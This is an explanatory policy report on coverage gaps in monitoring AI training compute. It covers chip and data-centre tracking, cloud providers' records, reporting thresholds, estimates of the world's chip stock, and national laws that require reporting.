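# Coverage gaps in monitoring AI training compute across regions, providers and jurisdictions

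## What compute monitoring is and what counts as a coverage gap

Compute monitoring means tracking who uses large amounts of AI computing power, where they use it and for what. Compute is short for computing power, here the power needed to train and run AI models. Governments have taken an interest in it because chips are physical objects and so are easier to track than data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern. Outsiders can detect it, its owner can deny others access to it, anyone can measure it, and very few companies make the hardware. By the paper's figures, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority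 of the most advanced AI chips.

The argument is strongest for training, the days or months of computation on data that set a model's parameters. Sastry and colleagues point out that running finished models (inference) takes more compute in total, but a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, which could be almost anywhere. Training a leading model is harder to spread across sites because the chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results, so they normally sit together on a fast network. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates the portability of training as very low for this reason. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). That many scarce chips, drawing close to full power for weeks, should be hard to overlook. The argument would weaken if developers learned to train well across many distant sites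 or on poorer chips, which Sastry and colleagues concede is possible.

### The units, at the scale of a weekend

Suppose a small company wants to adapt an existing language model to its own correspondence, and rents one server with eight H100s for 48 hours. The H100 is an AI chip, a processor built for AI workloads. The firm that owns the server and lets others use it is a compute provider, whether it is Amazon or a start-up with a single hall of machines. A cluster is many such servers networked to work on one task.

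Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. They measure hardware speed in FLOP per second. In practice, each of the eight chips performs a few hundred trillion operations per second, so the weekend's work totals roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

A US executive order that took effect in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until it was rescinded in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) equates this threshold to around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their theoretical speed. With Nvidia's rated peak for the H100, a little under 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, the same arithmetic gives just under 40,000 chips. On either figure, only a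 handful of organisations could carry out such a run.

### The chip, the site and the account

An authority can start monitoring when someone sells or moves a chip. Because chips have known specifications, a record of how many someone bought shows the most computing the buyer can do with them. A record of their location shows whether they have ended up in a country or company that is not allowed to have them. Neither record shows what the chips are doing, which is why Rahman and Tajdari consider registration and location checks insufficient. A sales record also doesn't show who is using the chips, because the buyer may rent them to a customer over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. Meters inside the chip could provide some of this missing information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes counters of clock cycles, ideally protected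 by a secure enclave in the processor, but this is a design for future monitoring.

A large AI data center is harder to hide than a crate of chips. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a large grid connection, and most such buildings are probably easy to find on satellite imagery. Some might be underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

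Locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are being used for. Its electricity use offers some evidence, because training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for long periods, while inference follows users' daily and weekly habits. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a faster pattern. During each step of a training run, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, and a meter on the building's supply could pick up that rhythm. In simulation, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it was not tested on measurements from a real multi-chip facility. The method detects a regular rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce, and even a perfect meter would not show whose job was running.

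An authority needs the cloud provider's account records, which show who pays, which hardware the customer ordered and how long the customer kept it. The provider cannot see what the same customer rents elsewhere, and it may not know who is behind a company name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud's many separate customers could all be one coordinated actor. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to keep such records.

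### What providers can tell from data they already hold

Heim and colleagues base their proposal on the customer account. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in policing money laundering. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they retain high-level information about customers and usage. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether the work matches what the customer has declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. A law may also require providers to report to the government, but that duty is separate from these roles.

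The most important claim for coverage is Heim and colleagues' technical argument that providers can determine a large workload's type (such as training or inference) and how much compute it used without reading the customer's code or data. They base their account of what providers collect on conversations, including six interviews with commercial providers, and on published data sets and privacy policies.

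| Data | Examples | What they help establish | Do providers collect them? | Can a customer distort them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Identity | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware ordered, hours used | Type and amount | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Type and amount | Yes | By changing the workload, probably with a loss of performance |
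| Server readings | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Type and amount | Some do | By changing the workload, probably with a loss of performance |
| Workload contents | Code, training data, settings | Details such as which data set the customer used | No | Providers normally cannot inspect them |

The amount is the easier half. A provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the time the customer had them and by an assumed rate of utilisation:

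compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

Billing records supply everything needed to calculate an account's total compute except utilisation. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper bound, while a realistic value gives an estimate that the provider can refine with measurements from the chips. The customer may have used this total for one large run or forty small ones, but none of the account's runs on that provider's machines can have exceeded it.

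The provider has to classify the work to separate those cases. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilisation, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic with the internet. Numerical precision is a poor sign of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points to large models that developers trained at low precision, although training was once commonly thought to need higher precision than inference.

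In 2024 there was little evidence that a classifier could tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, but at telling ten model architectures apart, and they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when each false positive could mean a report to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested the question directly. Their classifier used nine basic readings per chip, taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine models of Nvidia GPU, though it also flagged about 3% of the non-training runs as training. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the result doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on a cluster with 60,000. The half of the claim about the amount of compute is better supported, because an invoice provides most of the information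 needed.

### The five links

A coverage gap is relevant compute about which no responsible authority receives usable information. Relevant compute is whatever ought to be monitored, which has to be decided separately. Information is usable if the authority can connect it to a user and an amount of compute, and has the power to act on it. Five conditions must be met for an authority to receive usable information, and a gap exists if any one of them fails. The cases below are invented.

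1. **Chip recorded.** A record open to the authority shows the chip's type, owner and location. A distributor sells 4,000 chips to a furniture importer, who resells them for cash. The only entry still gives the address of a warehouse that the chips left a year ago.
2. **Site reported.** The operator has told the authority that the facility exists and how much capacity it has. A company lawfully buys AI chips and fills a former bitcoin-mining hall with them, in a country that asks nothing of data centres.
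3. **Customer identified.** The provider knows who is using the chips and who owns that user. A firm founded last month rents 2,000 chips for ten weeks and pays on time, and the provider never asks whose firm it is.
4. **Usage aggregated.** Someone adds up the customer's compute across accounts, providers and sites. A developer rents from five clouds under its own name. Each cloud supplies a fifth of the reportable amount and, correctly under the rules, reports nothing.
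5. **Authority able to act.** The body that receives the information may lawfully use it. A ministry finds a prohibited customer in its monthly returns, but its statute lets it compile statistics and nothing else.

Reporting laws and customer identification schemes each secure some of these links, but seldom all of them. Customer identification should also cover a developer with its own data centre, treating the owner as the customer. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape customer identification by describing its use as internal, and they note that a provider and a developer in the same company have a strong incentive to agree on a false report.

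One source of evidence can reveal a gap in another. If a data hall draws 30 megawatts but records show that its owner bought only 500 chips, which need far less power, an inspector has a reason to visit. But the discrepancy alone does not identify the unrecorded chips or their user, and the coverage gap remains until someone does.

Until recently, the United States had something close to the fifth case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricts shipments of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. But it had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It was therefore unsettled whether BIS could stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced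 AI Chips* (2026). BIS could have known every detail of such a rental and still lacked a clear power to forbid it. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 asserts that power. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier pressed Congress for a new statute, apparently because it believed it needed one, so the rule's legal basis is open to argument.

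### Misread data and deliberate exemptions

An authority can also miss a training run that it covered completely. Suppose all five links hold and a provider passes on full readings, but the analyst's software labels the run as inference. This is a detection failure. A better classifier or a second analyst might fix it, but more reporting would not. The error rates reported by Rahman and Tajdari and by Kimpson and colleagues measure failures of this kind. They don't measure how many chips or buildings send no readings to anyone, so a monitoring scheme could have an excellent classifier and very poor coverage.

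Lawmakers also exempt some compute on purpose. The November 2026 rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, though companies must report their use of the exception to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters, again subject to reporting. In both cases BIS gives up the right to refuse a licence but still receives information. With a reporting threshold, regulators also choose not to collect information about compute below it, such as a small company's use of eight chips for a weekend. Sastry and colleagues recommend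 leaving small-scale compute alone, partly to protect privacy. Whether an exemption is wise is a policy question, and counting exempt compute as a coverage gap would confuse it.

Exemptions create gaps when developers use them to avoid reporting compute that the rules were meant to cover. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^25 is exempt. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 among five clouds and it goes unreported, that is a gap in aggregation, because lawmakers wanted runs of that size reported. False declarations are harder to classify. If a company trains a chatbot but declares it as a recommender system, the authority has received a report, but a false one. Whether that counts as a coverage gap depends on what else the authority holds. If it also has power or usage readings that would have let a competent analyst spot the lie, it has failed at detection. If it has only the declaration,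 there is a coverage gap, because it has no usable information about that compute.

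## Deciding what must be covered and estimating how much is

Anyone looking for coverage gaps must first decide what monitoring should cover. Lawmakers can define that scope by the size of a training run, the speed of a cluster or the number of chips, and each measure leaves something out.

Most existing rules apply to individual training runs. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the rescinded US threshold. At 34% utilisation, about 3,800 H100s would reach the EU threshold in 90 days, while the US one would take about 38,000. The advantage is that the duty falls on developers of powerful models rather than on everyone with a server room, but the authority then depends on the developer's declaration or the provider's account records. Rules based on training runs also leave out compute used for anything else. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and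 finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. A developer's own experiments can also fall outside the rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models and hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

An authority can apply a cluster-speed threshold before anyone starts a run. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used such a threshold in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset of about 500 systems. They counted all AI chips on one contiguous campus as a single system, and included it if it had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system then operating. Counting by campus misses training runs spread over several campuses, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both done. A speed threshold must also name a numerical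 precision, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers it processes are half as long. The threshold should also cover badly networked clusters, which Pilz and colleagues included because an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost.

The 1% floor suits a study of leading systems, but it would make a poor legal threshold because it rises as the largest system grows. In March 2025 it was equivalent to 2,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in just under six months. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, for a time the largest known, is equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. One percent of that is 7,000 H100s, which could complete the same run in seven weeks.

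A scope defined by chip count is the easiest to check against sales and customs records, but it ignores differences between chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, while Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's raw speed. Weighting each chip by its speed corrects this for training but not for inference, because the H20 has fast memory and matches the H100 on some inference workloads, as Pilz and colleagues note. A chip count also doesn't show whether 10,000 chips are in one hall or spread across a thousand offices.

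### Whether small clusters can be ignored

There is a good case for watching only the large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone with 2,000 unrecorded H100s would need more than 23 years to repeat it. Training compute at the frontier has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so owners of small clusters fall further behind. On this view, an authority can leave many small gaps open and send its inspectors to the few sites where the next frontier model could be trained.

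The weakness is that the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years (10^26 ÷ 3²). The 2,000 H100s could then supply that compute in a little over six months.

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely, with threefold a year near the middle. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with an Epoch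 AI estimate that training compute for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

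*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives the highest estimate. For each capability level, it takes the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far and fits a line to their compute over time. It then averages the slopes using subjective weights. One participant in the discussion of this work considers 60-fold an overestimate but threefold too low.

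The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, or 38,000 H100s for 90 days, and applies each rate for two years.

| Improvement per year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10^25 | 15,000 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,200 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,400 |
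| 10-fold | High values in Epoch AI's review | 1.0 × 10^24 | 380 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 11 |

The last row is calculated from a disputed rate, and nobody has shown that such progress continues for two years at one capability level. The first row is probably too reassuring because it leaves out gains from better training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress. The catch-up rate matters most for monitoring, because the owner of a small hidden cluster would be copying what the leaders had already done. Threefold is therefore a reasonable planning figure only if the authority recognizes that it could easily prove too low.

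Developers can also start from someone else's model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of 10^26 FLOP would take about 380 H100s running for 90 days. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs and keeps much of its ability for far less compute. Developers can also stay below the threshold by reusing parts of existing models or expanding a small model into a larger one, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training*. Monitoring large clusters would reveal who trained the original model but not who adapted it afterwards.

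Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error, also weakens the case. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that this kind of training needs fewer parameter updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread over several sites.

A developer can improve a model's answers by spending more inference compute on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might let a model trained below the threshold match one trained above it. When the essay appeared, many of the techniques reached a plateau that extra compute could not overcome. One suggested fix is a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Serving many users this way takes many chips, so a threshold on a site's capacity still covers large-scale inference that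 a threshold on training runs misses.

Monitoring only training would miss a lot of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training to inference. OpenAI's split between R&D and inference was roughly even in 2025, according to reported figures used by Epoch AI.

The case for tolerating small gaps therefore holds for the next frontier model and for very large deployments, but not for capabilities that the leaders reached a few years ago. An authority worried about both should measure scope in chips weighted by speed, ask large sites for detailed reports, and ask smaller ones at least to register. The training-run threshold can stay as a first screen for powerful models, which is the role *Beyond Training* gives it. If progress is threefold a year, the authority would have to cut the floor to a third every year to keep one capability in scope. A floor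 of 2,000 H100s would drop to about 220 within two years, low enough to cover university departments and ordinary companies. At some point the intrusion would outweigh the benefit of coverage, so monitoring can only delay the spread of a capability.

### Estimating the world total

Nobody keeps a register of all AI chips, so the best estimates start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. A million TPUv7s thus count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

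Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by taking the AI computing revenue in the company's quarterly accounts, splitting it among chip models using management's comments, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. It attributes about $126 billion in revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At around $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million for $100 billion, which suggests a price nearer $25,000. The full model puts sales outside China at 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's own figures are 4 million and 3 million, so the errors partly cancel in the total.

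Other companies disclose less. Google does not publish the number of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates it from the revenue of Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, and an estimate of the chips' production cost. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is least confident in its numbers for Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of the 90% ranges for individual estimates span about a factor of two.

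By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million. Assuming the shorter delay makes the denominator of a coverage ratio about a third larger.

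These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI reports that the capacity chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold again, cumulative sales will pass 50 million by the end of 2026. Some of the 2026 data are consistent with this projection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter alone at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

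Company filings and disclosures help divide the total among owners and users. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that the owners of chips are not always their users, since most frontier developers rent. Its separate estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which is 38% of the higher figure for operating compute and 51% of the lower one. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reports this as electrical power, and Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google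 divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

Lists of clusters and data centres give a lower bound on total compute, because they include only what somebody has found. Epoch AI tracks the largest single sites, and the record capacity for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Unlike sales data, such lists give inspectors names and locations.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They built it by searching company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and reports on notable models, in English and Chinese. Its confirmed, operating systems contained 1.2 million chips, or 9–13% of the estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million in existence. A comparison with the reported holdings of eight large companies gave 14–16%.

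The average conceals large differences. The dataset includes up to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but under 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. For Amazon's cloud, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another. Pilz and colleagues offer several reasons for what is missing:

- Many companies keep their systems private so that competitors cannot judge their position.
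- The largest cloud companies may announce a flagship cluster and have no reason to mention the smaller ones. Google also had no outside buyers to impress with its TPUs.
- A search in two languages overlooks announcements in others.
- Chinese owners may avoid attention from US regulators, particularly if they hold smuggled chips.

A system missing from this dataset is not necessarily a coverage gap. Its owner may have told the authorities everything and the public nothing.

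### Calculating the coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is monitored compute divided by all compute that ought to be monitored. An analyst can calculate it in three ways:

coverage by chip count = monitored chips ÷ all chips in scope

coverage by capacity = sum of (monitored chips × speed per chip) ÷ sum of (all chips × speed per chip)

coverage of large clusters = monitored capacity in clusters above the threshold ÷ all capacity in clusters above the threshold

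A hypothetical country has 40,000 old chips, each worth 0.3 of an H100, and 60,000 new ones, each worth 2.3. The authority monitors all the old chips and half the new ones, so its coverage is 70% by chip count but 54% by capacity. If the 30,000 unmonitored new chips are on one campus, 20,000 of the monitored new chips are on another, and all the rest are at small sites, coverage of large clusters is 40%. A ministry could truthfully publish any of these three figures, so readers need to know which measure it used.

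All three depend on what "monitored" means. A strict test counts a chip as monitored only if all five links from chip to authority hold. Suppose there are 100,000 identical chips and the authority has records of 90% of them. Of the recorded chips, 80% are at sites that report. Providers have identified the customers for 70% of the capacity at those sites, and someone adds up usage across providers for 90% of that identified capacity.

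0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.45

Only 45% of the capacity is covered end to end, even if the authority can act on everything it receives. Identifying more customers would help more than perfecting the chip register. A perfect register would raise coverage to 50%, while identifying 90% of customers instead of 70% would raise it to 58%.

Multiplying works here because each percentage applies only to the chips that passed the link before. Real figures seldom come in that form. A customs office might estimate the recorded share of all chips, while a survey of cloud companies estimates the share of all capacity with identified customers. If 90%, 80%, 70% and 90% each describe the whole stock, the answer depends on whether the weak links fall in the same places:

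- If the failures coincide as far as possible, 30,000 chips account for all of them and coverage is 70%.
- If the failures never coincide, 70,000 different chips each fail at one link and coverage is 30%.
- If the failures are independent of one another, coverage is again about 45%.

The 70% case is not necessarily the safest. In it, 10,000 chips have no record, no reporting site, no identified customer and no aggregated usage. If they are H100s in one hall, their owner could complete a run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days without any authority learning of it. The same number of failures spread across small rented servers would worry an inspector less. An authority that publishes a coverage ratio should therefore also publish its estimate of the largest uncovered cluster.

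Any error in the estimated total also makes the ratio wrong. An authority with usable information on 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have covered 38% of the world's operating compute if the total was 16 million, and 50% if it was 12 million. The figure also goes out of date quickly as the stock grows. If the stock triples in a year and the authority covers none of the new chips, coverage of 45% falls to 15%.

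### Published figures and their omissions

No government appears to have published an end-to-end coverage ratio for its own monitoring. The available figures describe how much researchers have found in public sources.

| Published figure | What stands behind it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–20% of world AI supercomputer capacity (Pilz and colleagues) | A count of known systems, set against press and analyst estimates of the total | Nearly all of Google's TPUs, Apple's H100s, and almost all Nvidia chips made for China |
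| 10–20% of Chinese capacity (Pilz and colleagues) | The same count, set against a total from the market research firm IDC | Chinese-owned or Chinese-rented compute abroad |
| A matching system for about half of the 25 largest known training runs (Pilz and colleagues) | A check of each run, with official confirmation for only a third of the models | Runs that nobody announced |
| The "large majority" of AI compute in the sales data (Epoch AI) | A judgement, with no percentage | Smaller chip designers |

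China is the largest known gap in these data. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in the press and quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). The estimate excludes smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies use offshore. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese customers in a single category, so it cannot show how much each company holds. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound and omits China from its chart of planned capacity.

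Pilz and colleagues found no reliable national total outside China against which to measure their data's coverage. They therefore inferred from chips and companies that they cover a similar share of US capacity. They give no coverage figure for Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf states.

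## Mapping compute by country and by the law that reaches it

Few governments publish how much AI compute is on their territory, so researchers have used public information to map where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), report a census of six hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Three are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Customers of these clouds must choose a region, which is a group of connected data centres near a named city, and the selection of chips differs by region. In October 2023, the researchers used the companies' websites and ordering pages to record which of five Nvidia models customers could rent in each region.

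The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together almost half. The newest chips were more concentrated. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The census sorts countries by the best chip on offer, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

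| Group | Best chip available from the six clouds | Countries | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute North | A100 (launched 2020) or H100 | 17 | United States, China, India, Singapore |
| Compute South | V100 (launched 2017) | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Finland |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the groups to describe how a state could use its territory to regulate AI. A state in the Compute North could refuse to let a company train a model in its data centres until someone had audited the code and data. The older chips in the Compute South are better suited to running models than training them, so a state there could control which systems companies deploy from its data centres but would have little influence over how they are made. A state in the Compute Desert has neither option with these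 clouds.

The sorting is coarse, because one region with a handful of A100s puts a country in the top group. The researchers could not find out how many chips each region had. Cloud companies treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed, three of them from hyperscalers, could or would give one. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, smaller clouds, private clusters and government machines. Finland is in the Compute Desert even though LUMI, a publicly owned supercomputer in Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD GPUs.

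These omissions matter when looking for coverage gaps, because a hyperscaler's advertised regions are the easiest compute to find. One interviewee argued that any advanced chips smuggled into China were probably in private clusters, since a public cloud that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia.

A second census used the same method for nine providers, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, compared with 17 in 2023. The EU had 27 regions with AI chips, up from 11, but part of that increase must come from the added companies. China's count fell from 27 to 22, and Brazil was the only one left of the four South American countries where the first census had found GPUs. The providers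 may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips qualify. Either way, the two censuses do not show a reliable trend.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method and plans to automate the collection and add more providers and chip types. Its paper *The geography of AI compute*, which uses 2023 data, finds that the six cloud providers offered compute suited to training in 13 of the 38 member countries, compute suited only to deployment in four more, and no AI compute in the other 21. The OECD acknowledges that the method shows which chips are available in a place but not how many. Without those quantities, a count of regions cannot serve as the denominator of a coverage ratio.

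### Territory, operator and chip supplier

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the study behind the second census, divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country can do well on one level and badly on another. If Amazon runs a data centre in São Paulo with Nvidia chips, the compute is on Brazilian territory, but the operator and the chip supplier are American.

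If sovereignty requires both compute on a country's own territory and a domestic cloud company, only the US, China and a handful of European countries have it, ITPro reports. That result partly reflects the sample, since the census omits the small local cloud providers that are most likely to be domestic. Chip supply gives the supplier's government a different kind of control, which is strongest before the sale, when that government can still refuse an export or attach conditions. Once the chips are installed abroad, it needs another way to learn who is using them.

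The operator's nationality can give a state legal authority over a data centre abroad. Under international law, a state may regulate what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and may regulate its own people and companies even when they act abroad (the nationality principle). To estimate how often the nationality principle would matter, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 to compile a list of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion.

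American companies operated 18% of these projects, which made up 48% of the total value, the study's stand-in for compute. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value, though this is probably an underestimate because public information on Chinese projects is poor. Richardson and colleagues could not identify any operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the US share of value could be anywhere from 48% to 84%.

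Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% puts about 76% within reach of US law, because of either where it is or who operates it. This sum is rough because it mixes capacity with money and existing sites with planned ones, but it suggests that a duty on American cloud companies could extend monitoring to many countries that have no reporting law. How much information such a duty produced would depend on enforcement and the companies' cooperation, because several governments can claim authority over the same data centre.

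The EU is trying to limit such foreign claims over its most sensitive computing. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of assurance for cloud services. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, level 1 requires only that data be processed and stored in the EU, while level 3 requires European ownership and control, although the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has indicated that American companies would find the stricter levels difficult to reach because the US CLOUD Act can compel them to hand over data they host.

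Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two members leading Parliament's work want accredited auditors to assess the levels in the same way across the EU, so that providers cannot seek out the most lenient assessment. European ownership would make it easier for EU authorities to question a cloud provider but harder for American authorities, so the reform could close a coverage gap for the EU and create one for the United States.

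### The duties in force in late 2026

A government may have authority over a data centre without requiring any information from it. The table lists the main legal duties that could give an authority information about AI compute. US states are legislating quickly, so an auditor should check the current law in each one, including Illinois, before treating the list as complete.

| Place and law | Who reports | Threshold | To whom, and what | What escapes |
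| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission: notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Models that nobody puts on the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 FLOP, with some duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services: serious safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | The training run itself, its location and the owner of the chips |
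| New York, RAISE Act (main duties from 1 January 2027) | Large developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the Department of Financial Services: safety incidents | Much the same as in California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT: results of risk management | Smaller runs, and the provider's own records |
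| China, rules on algorithms and generative AI | Companies offering services to the public | No compute threshold; the service must be able to sway opinion or mobilise people | Cyberspace Administration of China: algorithm filing and security assessment | Models for internal use or research |
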